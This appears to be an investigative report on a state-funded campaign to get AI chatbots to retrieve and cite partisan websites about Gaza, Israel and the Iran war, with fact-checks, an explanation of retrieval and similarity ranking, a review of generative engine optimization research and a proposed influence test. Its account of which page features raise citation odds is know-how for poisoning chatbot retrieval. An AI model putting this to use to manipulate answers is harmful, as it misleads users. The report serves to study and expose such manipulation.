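Fact Signal's pages on hunger include one about whether there was a famine and another with a web address about shattering "the big Gaza famine lie". In them, Clock Tower X argues that the numbers didn't support the claim of famine and that the problem was getting aid safely to people inside Gaza, for which it mostly blames Hamas. A December 2025 article on Compassion Pulse describes daily convoys of food, medicine and fuel "even during heavy fighting", with Israeli forces guarding trucks against looters. The four key points at the top of the article don't mention the blockade earlier that year, when Israel let in no aid for about eleven weeks.

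The record here is technical. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed system for grading hunger, has three tests for famine, which NPR's *What does it take for a famine to be declared in Gaza* (2025) sets out:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two in every 10,000 adults die each day from causes other than injury.

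In May 2025 the IPC put 12% of Gaza's people in the worst category and another 44% one step below it. On 22 August it declared a famine in Gaza City.

Israel had been denying starvation in Gaza for weeks. On 27 July, Netanyahu said there was no starvation there and no policy of starvation. The German broadcaster DW contrasted his statement with mounting evidence from aid agencies and eyewitnesses. The fact-checker PolitiFact cited UN figures of 74 deaths from malnutrition in 2025, 63 of them in July. Government spokesman David Mencer accused Hamas of engineering a famine, but EBU Spotlight, a verification service of Europe's public broadcasters, found that multiple sources heavily disputed many of his claims.

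After the famine declaration, critics attacked its method. *The Fine Print of the Famine Declaration in Gaza* (2025), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, called the declaration neither impartial nor methodologically sound. The IPC's rules already allowed for two measures of child malnutrition, with a 30% threshold for weight for height and a 15% threshold for upper-arm circumference, which is quicker to measure in a war zone. A popular accusation, that the IPC had halved its malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15%, confused the two. *The figures don't add up on the UN-backed Gaza famine report*, a JC opinion article that rejects the famine finding, concedes that the truth about the supposed rule change is "more nuanced".

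A better objection is that too few deaths were reported. Among 500,000 adults, the third test would mean about 100 deaths a day, far more than the reported deaths from malnutrition. Wagenheim argues in *UNICEF data show there was no famine in Gaza* that the bodies a famine should produce "are simply nowhere to be found". Part of the explanation is that hungry people often die of infections, and no one records those deaths as starvation. The IPC also had to infer mortality from other evidence, because the system for recording deaths had largely broken down. Its rules allow this, but it makes the third test the weakest part of the finding.

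Fact Signal could reasonably have made that argument. Instead, the death toll article says that aid interference and hoarding don't establish "a population-wide famine", which isn't what the IPC had declared. By December 2025, after the ceasefire, the IPC no longer classified any part of Gaza as in famine, so both articles and chatbot answers on the subject should specify dates and places.

### The alliance and American politics

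The material on the alliance is much more upbeat and generally harder to check. Clock Tower X's *A Strategic Power Move* (2026), published on Allyvia in February, announces that the United States is building a nuclear power plant in Israel to supply data centers for AI. It names no agency, builder, location or cost. It correctly states that US law generally bars nuclear transfers to Israel, which never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It proposes to get around this by putting the plant under "American sovereignty", like a military base or an embassy. But embassies and bases abroad remain the territory of the host country, so the comparison doesn't support the claim.

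Culturavia's main theme is that the two countries share values. An article in the same filing describes Israel as the region's only democracy with competitive elections and universal suffrage, and links to the Knesset's website and a report on the Supreme Court's first Muslim justice. Arab citizens of Israel do vote and hold office, but Palestinians in the West Bank aren't citizens and can't vote for the government whose army rules them. The apartheid article on a sister site makes this fairly clear. Clock Tower X's *Christianity in Israel* (2026) similarly limits its claim to Israel, saying that Christian communities are growing "within Israeli borders", which leaves out the Christians of Bethlehem and Gaza.

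The United States has been giving Israel $3.8 billion a year in military aid under an agreement that runs to 2028, which is awkward for this theme. A June article filed by Clock Tower X (2026) dismisses the problem: "The language of donor and recipient belongs to another era." It argues that Israel's combat experience has shaped American military doctrine and that joint exercises improve readiness. Both claims are plausible, but they don't establish whether the benefits to Americans are worth the cost of the aid.

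Paxpoint talks about coexistence but devotes much of its content to Palestinian failings. Clock Tower X's *Promised Reform, Old Practice* (2026) argues that the Palestinian Authority still pays prisoners and the families of "martyrs" despite promising reform. In January, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a Paxpoint article that treats disarming Hamas as a non-negotiable condition of the peace plan's second phase. Other articles are about Americans. Cognitura's piece on the PFLP traces the group's supporters through campus protests. In June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a Fact Signal article that presents "globalize the intifada" as a slogan with genocidal intent, while noting that supporters describe it as a call for solidarity.

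### The Iran war

After the sites turned to the Iran war in the spring of 2026, Shaw found articles that presented the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights and linked anti-war protesters to funding networks connected with the Chinese Communist Party. The articles also described the killing of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei as the inevitable end of a conflict that Iran had started in 1979. The Examiner reported that within weeks of the first strikes, the network had published hundreds of pages arguing that the war was necessary, that Iran had provoked it, that it was hurting Russia and China, and that it might bring democracy to Iran.

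Many of these claims were predictions or judgments about a war that had barely begun, so no official finding could settle them. When the writers reported events, they mixed ordinary news and partisan sources. Clock Tower X (2026) cited the Jerusalem Post and the Middle East Forum, a hawkish American think tank, in a March article on Iranian threats to Gulf infrastructure and drone attacks on bases in the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait.

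Clock Tower X also spread the message by email. On 22 April it sent one from an Allyvia address under the name "The Truth about Iran", warning that "if you mess with America, there are consequences". Clock Tower X (2026) filed a copy in May. Justorium published a legal argument when fighting broke out again in June. Clock Tower X's *Israel Had No Choice* (2026) argues that failing to respond to Iran's latest missile attack would have signaled weakness.

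By July, Fact Signal was again publishing long articles about Gaza, with links to material about the war on Iran. In the article on the death toll, phrases such as "urban warfare" and "civilian-combatant classification" repeatedly link to the same page, which accuses Iran of endangering civilians.

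## How the pages were built to be retrieved and cited

AI companies don't publish how their chatbots choose sources, but some of the interfaces they sell to programmers return the searches a model ran and the pages it got back, which is enough to reconstruct most of the process. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, then put the same questions to ChatGPT and Gemini again to record their searches. The questions were about home internet and business software, and the models were small, cheap versions, so the figures may differ for politics and for the chatbots most people use. The steps in choosing sources are probably much the same, and Clock Tower X could influence nearly all of them.

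### From question to answer

A chatbot rarely searches for the user's exact words. ChatGPT splits a question into about four short keyword queries and keeps 43% of the question's words. It adds the current year to almost a quarter of its queries and a brand the user never mentioned to more than a quarter. Gemini writes about three queries that stay closer to the question. Both write new queries each time a question is asked. When Chen and Koudas ran the same question twice in a day, ChatGPT's two sets of queries overlapped by less than 3%.

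A page aimed at a single phrase would therefore miss most of ChatGPT's searches. A set of pages on related questions has a better chance of matching them, and the Clock Tower sites have several separate pages on Israel's aims and conduct in Gaza. Perplexity's searches vary less. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of repeated questions, found that Perplexity used the same query throughout 298 of 400 sets of repeats, while ChatGPT did so in only 2.

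The queries then go to an index, a catalogue of pages that crawlers have already visited. Clock Tower X's contract called for monthly search engine optimization, and its sites link heavily to one another, which at least helps crawlers find new pages. But success on Google or Bing doesn't translate directly to ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas ran ChatGPT's own queries on both search engines and found that 97% of the pages it had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results, and 99% from Bing's top 30. About half of those pages came from websites that had a different page in Google's top 50, so a website's general standing may help even when the particular page doesn't rank well. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude searches the web through other companies' infrastructure, so its results can vary from one moment to the next. Anthropic also said it reviews cases where low-quality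 sources reach users and tries to make them rarer.

Next the system ranks the candidates, mainly by how closely they match the queries and by signals of quality such as links from other websites. It passes the highest-ranked ones to the model. For each question, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages on average and cited 3. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first, 12% of those ranked sixth to tenth, and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth.

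The model then writes an answer and attaches citations. The order of the sources can still affect which ones it cites. When Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source 60% of the time if the source came first and 43% if it came last. Gemini's model showed no such difference. A page's layout could also help at this stage by making a usable sentence easy to find. The Compassion Pulse article on aid convoys, for example, opens with four key points.

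### How similarity ranking works

To compare a question with a page, a search system first turns each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program learns from large amounts of text to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings, so "car" and "automobile" end up close together although they share no letters in sequence worth matching. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

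$$\text{similarity}(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

*q* is the question's list of numbers and *p* is the page's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If all the numbers are zero or more, the result lies between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (the same direction).

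Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has a plain meaning. The invented example below uses three numbers with plain meanings. Suppose someone asks whether military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States, and the index holds two pages. One is an advocacy article that repeats the question in its title and opening lines. The other is a careful report on the whole history of US-Israeli relations, including what the alliance costs.

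| Text | Military cooperation | Benefit to the US | Other subjects | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Advocacy article | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.96 |
| General report | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

For the advocacy article, the top of the fraction is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24. Both lists have a length of 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For the report, the top is 3×2 + 4×1 + 0×2 = 10 and the lengths are 5 and 3, so the similarity is 10/15, or about 0.67. The article scores much higher, although the report is the better source. Making the report twice as thorough wouldn't raise its score, because doubling its numbers to 4, 2 and 4 leaves the similarity at 0.67. The formula measures what a text is about, not whether it is true, complete or independent.

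Many systems score passages instead of whole pages. If the report has one paragraph that directly addresses the question, with numbers of, say, 2, 2 and 1, that paragraph scores 0.93. Quality signals could then raise it above the article.

Retrieval programs can rank a document that lacks the answer above one that contains it. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested several programs on pairs of documents that differed in one respect, with 250 questions for each comparison. The programs ranked documents higher if they were short, gave the answer near the beginning, repeated names or matched the question's exact wording. When the question was who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a text that merely repeated the game's title three times outranked one that named the publisher, Ubisoft, between sentences about a town in Nigeria. When a document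 without the answer combined several of these features, the programs ranked the document with the answer above it less than 10% of the time.

The test was deliberately harsh, because the losing documents contained irrelevant padding that few real pages would have. Commercial search systems also use more than one program to rank results. But some of the Clock Tower articles would suit a retriever of this kind. Fact Signal's death toll article repeats its main legal point so often that a system that cuts pages into passages will find it in almost any passage it picks.

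### Market Brew's simulation

Market Brew sells a "Chameleon Search Engine", software that imitates search engines, and promises clients that they can forecast a page's ranking before they publish it. In a sponsored article, *We Figured Out How AI Overviews Work*, the company says its engineers reverse-engineered the summaries that Google places above its search results. The method it describes uses cosine similarity to compare the embeddings of texts and groups similar texts into clusters. According to the company, Google ignores or demotes a page that falls outside the most relevant cluster.

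Market Brew's free *AI Mode Visualizer* shows roughly how such a simulation works. It takes a web page and up to ten questions, cuts the page into 700-character passages, and scores each passage against each question. A writer can then change a passage and see whether its score rises. The tool can also take a single question and generate related searches that an AI system might derive from it.

Axios reported that the team built a simulated AI platform for the Israeli campaign and tested whether it drew on the websites' content. The team found that the platform was most likely to pick up information that was well sourced, factual in tone and tightly organized. A simulation lets a writer test many versions of a paragraph without publishing them or waiting for a crawler to return.

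Market Brew adjusts its own model until the results resemble Google's or OpenAI's, and its clients then adjust their pages. It cannot adjust those companies' algorithms. Some descriptions made the software sound more powerful. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, summarizing reports from September 2025, wrote that Clock Tower X would use it "to adjust algorithms" and that the websites would influence ChatGPT by training it on large datasets.

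The simulation is useful only if it resembles the real thing, and Axios reported no comparison between the two. Chen and Koudas's results suggest that a close match would be hard to achieve with embeddings alone. ChatGPT's ranking of pages correlated only weakly with how well they matched its queries in meaning (0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Most of the ranking depended on signals that Chen and Koudas couldn't observe. Knowing Google's system well doesn't solve the problem even for Gemini, Google's own chatbot, since 93% of the pages it cited were missing from Google's top 50. Market Brew acknowledges in its instructions for the free tool that "no single factor determines organic performance" and advises against padding a page with repetition.

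So the team could probably use the simulation to check whether a page was on topic, but it would predict poorly whether ChatGPT would cite that page the following week. Market Brew has a commercial interest in the claim that its method works, and so does Parscale, whose firm invests in the company.

### The first study of GEO

This kind of work is called generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and arranging web pages so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve and cite them. *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) describes it as search engine optimization for an age when people want an answer from a chatbot instead of a list of links.

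The name comes from *GEO*, a 2023 paper by Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues. They assembled 10,000 questions, including real search queries, debate topics and Oxford essay questions, and collected the top five Google results for each. The main test used 1,000 of these questions. GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, wrote an answer to each from its five pages and cited them. The researchers then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

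They measured a page's visibility by its share of the words in the answer. A sentence counted toward the page it cited, and sentences near the beginning counted for more. Five pages with equal shares would each score about 20, and unaltered pages averaged 19.3. These are the results for the unaltered page and six of the nine rewrites:

| Change to the page | Visibility | Difference |
|---|---|---|
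| None | 19.3 | |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7 | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | +27% |
| Adopt an authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Add keywords from the question | 17.7 | −8% |

On Perplexity, a commercial product, adding quotations raised a page's visibility by about a fifth, while adding extra keywords again lowered it. Pages that Google ranked low gained the most. When the researchers optimized all five pages at once by adding citations, the fifth-ranked page more than doubled its visibility while the top page lost 30%. Aggarwal and colleagues welcomed this as a chance for small websites to compete with large ones, but a new website backed by a government could benefit in the same way.

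The table seems to support two of the Market Brew team's conclusions, on sources and on tone. But text could score well in the experiment by appearing to contain evidence, and nobody checked whether the evidence was good. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriting model improved an article on robots by inserting an unsourced "staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement". Fact Signal's circular references might have done just as well in such a test.

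A bigger limitation is that the researchers gave the model five pages and altered one, so their figures apply only to the last step, after the search has found the pages. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most later GEO research has used the same setup. This setup may also explain why keywords did so badly. Stuffing a page with words from the question adds nothing once the model has the page, but the same words might have helped the search find it.

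### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers used software to find the best way to rewrite a page. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) presented a system that identifies what kind of content an AI search engine favors and rewrites pages to match. It outperformed earlier methods and still worked well on documents that started with little visibility. *E-GEO* (2025) compared fifteen handwritten rules for rewriting product listings with an automatic optimizer on five AI systems. The optimizer beat all the rules and arrived at much the same style for every system, so a page may not need a different version for each chatbot.

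*E-GEO* also tested a defense, which was to add one clause to the model's instructions telling it to flag questionable content. The clause put blatant manipulation at a disadvantage and pushed the optimizer toward ordinary prose. This would do little against most of the Clock Tower pages, which already read like ordinary prose and whose problems are mostly omissions.

Chen and Koudas are more skeptical of GEO. They cite a recent benchmark in which most GEO methods had no effect or did harm, while conventional search optimization still worked. Their own data show how a useless technique can look effective. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions got 18% more citations than pages without one, but such blocks are more common on popular websites, which get more citations anyway. When Chen and Koudas compared pages only with others on the same website, the advantage disappeared (−3%,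 within the range of chance). The same happened with summary boxes, author boxes and the hidden labels that describe a page's content to search engines.

The trade sells at least one other remedy with little evidence that it works. Some websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which gives AI systems a short guide to the site's contents. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* cites a study of 137,210 domains, 28% of which had such a file. No one had ever requested 97% of those files.

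Pages that closely matched the questions people ask did get more citations. Among pages of the same website, those with titles one standard deviation closer to the questions got 14% more citations, and those with a closely matching paragraph got 16% more. On websites that didn't belong to one of the companies in question, the figures were 24% and 26%. A matching paragraph helped on all three chatbots, but a matching title made no difference on ChatGPT, presumably because it rewrites the question so thoroughly.

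Even so, wording has a limited effect. All the page features together explained 2.8% of the differences in ChatGPT citations between pages of the same website, while how often and how high ChatGPT's search returned the page explained 32%. Pages may also go uncited for technical reasons. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that most GEO research considers only the text, although a chatbot's software may fail to read a page's code properly or run out of room for the page.

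New websites have a further disadvantage. ChatGPT's odds of citing a page were 1.6 times as high if the page belonged to a website that the model would recommend without searching. Allyvia and Fact Signal were new in late 2025 and had invented names, so they probably lacked this advantage. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found that official, news and specialist websites received 88% of ChatGPT's citations, 87% of Google's and 79% of Perplexity's. ("Absorption" here means the use of a page in a live answer, not its entry into training data.) Other websites received roughly a fifth of Perplexity's citations, and Perplexity also cited more pages per answer, typically 13 to 18, compared with 3 to 9 for ChatGPT.

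The closest study to the campaign's subject matter is *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), whose 712 questions covered politics, health and the environment. ChatGPT cited the most sources in that study, almost 15 per answer, which shows how much these counts depend on the product version and the type of question. Its citations were also the most concentrated on a few websites. Copilot's were the least concentrated, followed by Perplexity's. Those two chatbots were the ones that cited Clock Tower sites in answers to Drop Site News in July. This may be a coincidence, but a chatbot that spreads its citations widely gives an obscure website more chances to be cited.

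### Eligible or persuasive?

Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that making information "structured, sourced, and aligned" makes an AI system more likely to retrieve it. He says this makes facts eligible for an answer, but that persuading the system directly is impossible.

He is right that retrieval comes first and that a website owner can't argue with the model. When Chen and Koudas repeated their main set of questions, all 22,315 citations they recorded were to pages that ChatGPT's search had returned. But there is only poor evidence that the model weighs the retrieved pages on their merits, as his distinction suggests.

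Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models a disputed yes-or-no question, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, along with two real paragraphs from the web that supported opposite answers. They recorded which paragraph the model's answer matched. Adding scientific references to a paragraph or changing its style had little effect on the answer, and sometimes a slightly negative one. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question made the model's answer substantially more likely to match that paragraph, even though the line contained no evidence.

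The models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, and the researchers had told them to rely only on the text provided. Newer chatbots may judge sources better. If the finding still holds, relevance helps a search find a page and then gives that page more influence on the answer than the others. The page could change the answer even if its argument wouldn't convince a person.

The effect can be harmful when the page is wrong. In experiments by Fayyaz and colleagues, a language model performed 34% worse with the misleading documents that retrievers favored than with no documents at all. The method that makes facts eligible for retrieval works equally well for falsehoods. Clock Tower X's contract promised "GPT framing results", which covers what chatbots would answer as well as which pages they could find.

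The research also complicates the Market Brew team's three conclusions. Aggarwal and colleagues found that citing sources gives a page a larger share of the answer, while Wan and colleagues found that references don't bring the model over to the page's side. Both results can be true, since a chatbot can quote a page at length and still disagree with it. Wan and colleagues also saw little benefit from a factual tone. Chen and Koudas found some support for tight organization. Among pages with the same search ranking, shorter pages and pages with more headings did better. The feature with the most evidence is a close match to the question. It isn't on the team's list as Axios reported it, though Stouffer's word "aligned" may refer to it. The websites have this feature because their titles are worded like questions.

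Stouffer's better defense is that a chatbot usually reads many pages, so one government-funded article among 26 shouldn't decide the answer, though that depends on what the other 25 are.

### Data voids and leading questions

Researchers at Microsoft used the term "data void" for a search where the available information is scarce, absent or very poor. Anyone who publishes a few pages on the subject can then dominate the results. An ordinary search engine would show the user a thin and odd-looking list of links, but the shortage of sources is harder to notice when a chatbot turns the same few pages into a fluent paragraph.

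*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a case from January 2025 in which Russian state media invented a Danish pilot, Jepp Hansen, and claimed that he had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainians. Almost nothing else on the web used that name, apart from material about an obscure 19th-century emigrant, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact. NewsGuard also asked ten chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists from many countries had covered, and nine correctly called it a Russian atrocity.

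NewsGuard, which rates news sources and sells data on false claims to AI companies, reported that chatbots repeated falsehoods from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating each one from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to the Pravda network, usually with some warning. The researchers criticized NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and not publishing the full set.

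The two sides disagree about how worried people should be, but they agree that the problem lies in narrow topics with little other coverage. In the audit, almost all of the 34 answers with Pravda links came from prompts about narrow claims that hardly anyone else had covered. The auditors concluded that the problem arises only when a user asks something very specific on a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards also fail. Neither estimate is conclusive, because the auditors' sample was small and Sadeghi's employer sells a product that addresses the threat.

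A leading question can have a similar effect even on a well-covered subject. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Some questions were neutral, such as whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers. Biased questions contained an assumption, such as when Ukraine would surrender, given its recruitment problems. The most loaded questions asked for material to support a fixed view. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to the neutral questions, 18% for the biased ones and 24% for the most loaded. Each figure is based on about 100 answers, so the difference between 11% and 18% could be chance, but the difference between 11% and 24% is less likely to be.

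The similarity formula helps explain this. Each side in a political dispute has its own vocabulary, and a question in one side's words scores as more similar to pages that use them. If the chatbot keeps those words when it rewrites the question as searches, the search returns that side's pages, and the model summarizes them. This can happen even when the user didn't mean to ask a leading question.

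Drop Site's question to Perplexity, about whether more military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, illustrates both problems. The alliance's supporters and Allyvia use the words "cooperation" and "benefits", while news articles and critics tend to discuss "aid", "arms sales" or "conditions". A user who asked whether Washington should cut military aid would probably have got different sources.

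The campaign can therefore dominate search results much more easily on some subjects than on others. For the number of civilians killed in Gaza, a search can draw on the United Nations, medical journals, Wikipedia and years of reporting, and Fact Signal has to compete with all of them. Another Allyvia article covers how Israel's integration into CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, changed regional security, and far fewer people have written about that. Breaking news also creates temporary voids. In the first days of the war with Iran, little settled information was available on many questions Americans might have asked, and the Clock Tower sites were already publishing answers.

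## What chatbots did when reporters asked them

Four news organizations have published tests of whether chatbots cite the Clock Tower sites. The two that ran tests in spring 2026 got no citations, and the two that reported in July got some.

Drop Site News published the most detail. Besides the question about military cooperation, its reporters asked about the benefits of technological cooperation between the United States and Israel. In response to that question, three chatbots, including Google's Gemini, listed Clock Tower sites among their sources, according to NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026).

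| Published in 2026 | Who asked | Chatbot | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Not published | No citations |
| 25 April | Axios | ChatGPT | A search about Israel and Hamas, using language from one of the sites | No citations |
| Mid-July | Wall Street Journal, according to Ynet | Not specified | Not specified | Links to sites such as Allyvia "at times" |
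| 28 July | Drop Site News | Perplexity | "Is it beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel?" | "Yes", with Allyvia as the top source |
| 28 July | Drop Site News | Copilot | Not specified | Cited Clock Tower sites |
| 28 July | Drop Site News, according to NoonPost | Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity | The benefits of technological cooperation | Clock Tower sites among the sources |

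Gemini is the only chatbot reported both with and without citations to the sites. It had none in March and at least one in July. This doesn't necessarily mean the sites had become easier to find, because the Examiner didn't publish its prompts and a question about technological cooperation suits the sites unusually well.

The two July questions known to have produced citations were both about cooperation between the two countries. Drop Site's headline was about how chatbots answer questions about Gaza, a subject on which the sites compete with far more sources. An answer about military partnership is weak evidence of how the same chatbot would answer a question about famine or civilian deaths.

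Drop Site also asked several chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint.org. Because the question included the site's address, the answers could show whether a chatbot would mention the Israeli sponsor, but not whether it would have found Paxpoint on its own.

Later coverage seems to have added no new trials. YAC News's 2 October summary of the evidence still relied on Drop Site's test from July. It concluded that at least two commercial chatbots had "surfaced" the campaign's product, which fairly describes what the published tests establish.

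### The claim of success

Parscale's team told Axios in April that it was "seeing success" and that popular AI systems were incorporating information from the sites into their responses, but it declined to provide data. Axios' own search found no examples. That doesn't contradict the team's claim, because the team may have tried thousands of questions, and a single citation would be enough to count as "incorporating information."

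The team probably has some figures, since it would be strange to build a simulated AI platform and never check the real ones. To make the claim believable, the team would have to publish the questions it asked, the dates, the chatbots and the share of answers that cited a site, with the failures included. The firm also had a commercial reason to sound confident, because Israel had just renewed its contract.

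Drop Site News went further than the team did. It ended its headline with "It's Working" and attributed that verdict to disinformation experts who had reviewed its analysis of chatbot queries and training data. It concluded that tens of millions of Americans were "increasingly likely" to receive answers that Parscale had manipulated.

The experts' verdict is reasonable if "working" means that chatbots sometimes use the sites, but the rest of it needs different evidence. Showing that such answers are increasingly likely would require asking the same chatbots the same questions on at least two dates. "Tens of millions" is the number of Americans who use chatbots, not the number who have received an answer that drew on Allyvia. Calling an answer manipulated implies that it would have been different without the sites, and none of the published tests examined that.

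### How little a few failures prove

The two spring tests are even weaker evidence than the July ones. Suppose a chatbot has a probability *p* of citing a Clock Tower site each time someone asks a certain kind of question. The chance that *n* independent questions all produce no citation is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest citation rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run of failures, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

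$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the true rate after *n* tries without a hit could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The approximation is inaccurate for very small samples, so the table also gives the exact bound.

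| Questions asked, none with a citation | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no use | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Axios reported one search, and that result alone is compatible with ChatGPT citing the sites in 95% of its answers to such questions. Nobody thinks the rate is close to that, but the reasons for doubting it come from other evidence. If the Examiner tried ten prompts on each chatbot, each of the three could still have been citing the sites in a quarter of its answers. Even 100 answers in a row without a citation would be compatible with a rate of 3%.

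The rule also assumes that the tries are independent and that the questions are relevant. Ten rewordings of one question about Hamas provide much less evidence than ten separate questions. A failure on Hamas, which news organizations have covered for decades, is also weak evidence about a narrower subject such as technological cooperation.

ChatGPT rewrites questions before it searches, so much of the language Axios borrowed from a site may never have reached the search. The wording may therefore have favored the site less than expected, which would make the site's failure less telling.

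One citation proves that a chatbot can cite Allyvia, but it doesn't show much about how often this happens. If Drop Site got its "Yes" on the first question it tried, the same arithmetic gives a lower bound of 5% for the rate of "Yes" answers to questions of that kind. If the reporters had needed 20 questions to get one "Yes", the bound would fall to about 0.3%.

Answers also change from one run to the next. Perplexity tends to reuse the same search query when someone repeats a question, so its citation of Allyvia may be easier to reproduce than a citation by ChatGPT would be. But Perplexity isn't consistent across similar questions. In August, reporters tested its use of pages from the Hanover Institute, the other contractor's site. Midlane (2026) wrote in *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* that Perplexity used none of them when Novara Media asked, while the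 Jerusalem Post found that it relied on them heavily.

### Citation, repetition and influence

It is easy to see when a chatbot cites a site, but finding out whether its answer repeats the site's claim requires comparing the two texts. The most important question for judging the campaign is whether the answer would have been different without the site, which no one can tell from a single answer.

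Perplexity's reply shows how hard it is to tell whether the campaign changed an answer. It cited Allyvia, and its "Yes" agrees with Allyvia's position, but many others argue the same thing, including American officials of both parties. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that the facts his firm publishes are "fully aligned with longstanding U.S. policy". If he is right, a chatbot without access to Allyvia could have given the same reply and cited government pages instead.

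It is also possible that the remaining sources were mixed, and that a page closely matching the question changed the chatbot's answer from "it depends" to "Yes". The published answer would look the same in both cases.

The three outcomes also don't always occur together. A chatbot may cite a page to reject it, as some did with Russian propaganda. It may repeat a claim from a page it doesn't link to. It may also cite a page and repeat its claim when it would have given the same answer without that page, because several other pages made the same claim.

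### A test that would measure influence

NoonPost identified the comparison that is missing. Researchers would ask the same question with the source available and with the source blocked, and compare the results over a large number of sessions. In practice, the test could go like this:

1. Choose the questions before seeing any answers. They should sound like ordinary users and cover crowded subjects (deaths in Gaza) as well as thin ones (technological cooperation). Each should come in a neutral version and in versions that lean each way, such as whether Washington should expand or reduce military cooperation.
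2. Run every question many times with normal search and many times with all the Clock Tower sites excluded. Some of the interfaces that AI companies sell to programmers can exclude named websites. The two kinds of run should alternate, so that breaking news or a software update affects both equally.
3. Remove the links and give the answers to readers who don't know which kind of run produced them. The readers score how favorable each answer is to Israel's position and mark whether it contains particular claims from the sites.
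4. Compare two batches of normal runs with each other. Since chatbots vary anyway, the sites have had an effect only if blocking them changes the answers by more than this ordinary variation.

Detecting a small change in a chatbot's answers takes many runs. If a chatbot answers "yes" to a question half the time when the sites are blocked, researchers need roughly 390 answers with the sites blocked and 390 with them available to detect a rise to 60%, by the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect). Detecting a rise to 55% takes about 1,600 of each.

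The average effect is likely to be smaller still, because the sites can influence an answer through search only when the search returns them:

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share of answers that use a site} \times \text{change in those answers}$$

If a chatbot retrieved a Clock Tower page for 5% of questions, and the page raised the chance of a "yes" by 20 percentage points in those cases, the overall chance of a "yes" would rise by one percentage point. Detecting that increase directly would take about 39,000 answers in each of the two groups being compared.

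Measuring the two parts separately would take much less work. Researchers could first count how often the sites turn up in searches. For searches that returned one, they could save all the retrieved pages, replace the Clock Tower page with the next page in the ranking, and have the model write the answer again many times. Since the other pages stay the same, any consistent change in the answers must come from the replacement. Multiplying the two results gives the average effect across all searches.

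Neither version of the test would capture everything. Excluding a website from search doesn't remove what a model may have learned from it in training, or copies of its claims on other websites. The chatbot versions sold to programmers can also behave differently from the apps most people use. But a university or a large newspaper could easily run such a test, and Parscale's team, with its simulated platform, could have run one before it claimed success.

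### What audits of Russian propaganda found

Researchers have collected far more figures on the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, a much bigger operation than Clock Tower X. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported 150 sites in the network, and NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* gives its 2024 output as 3.6 million articles spreading 207 false claims.

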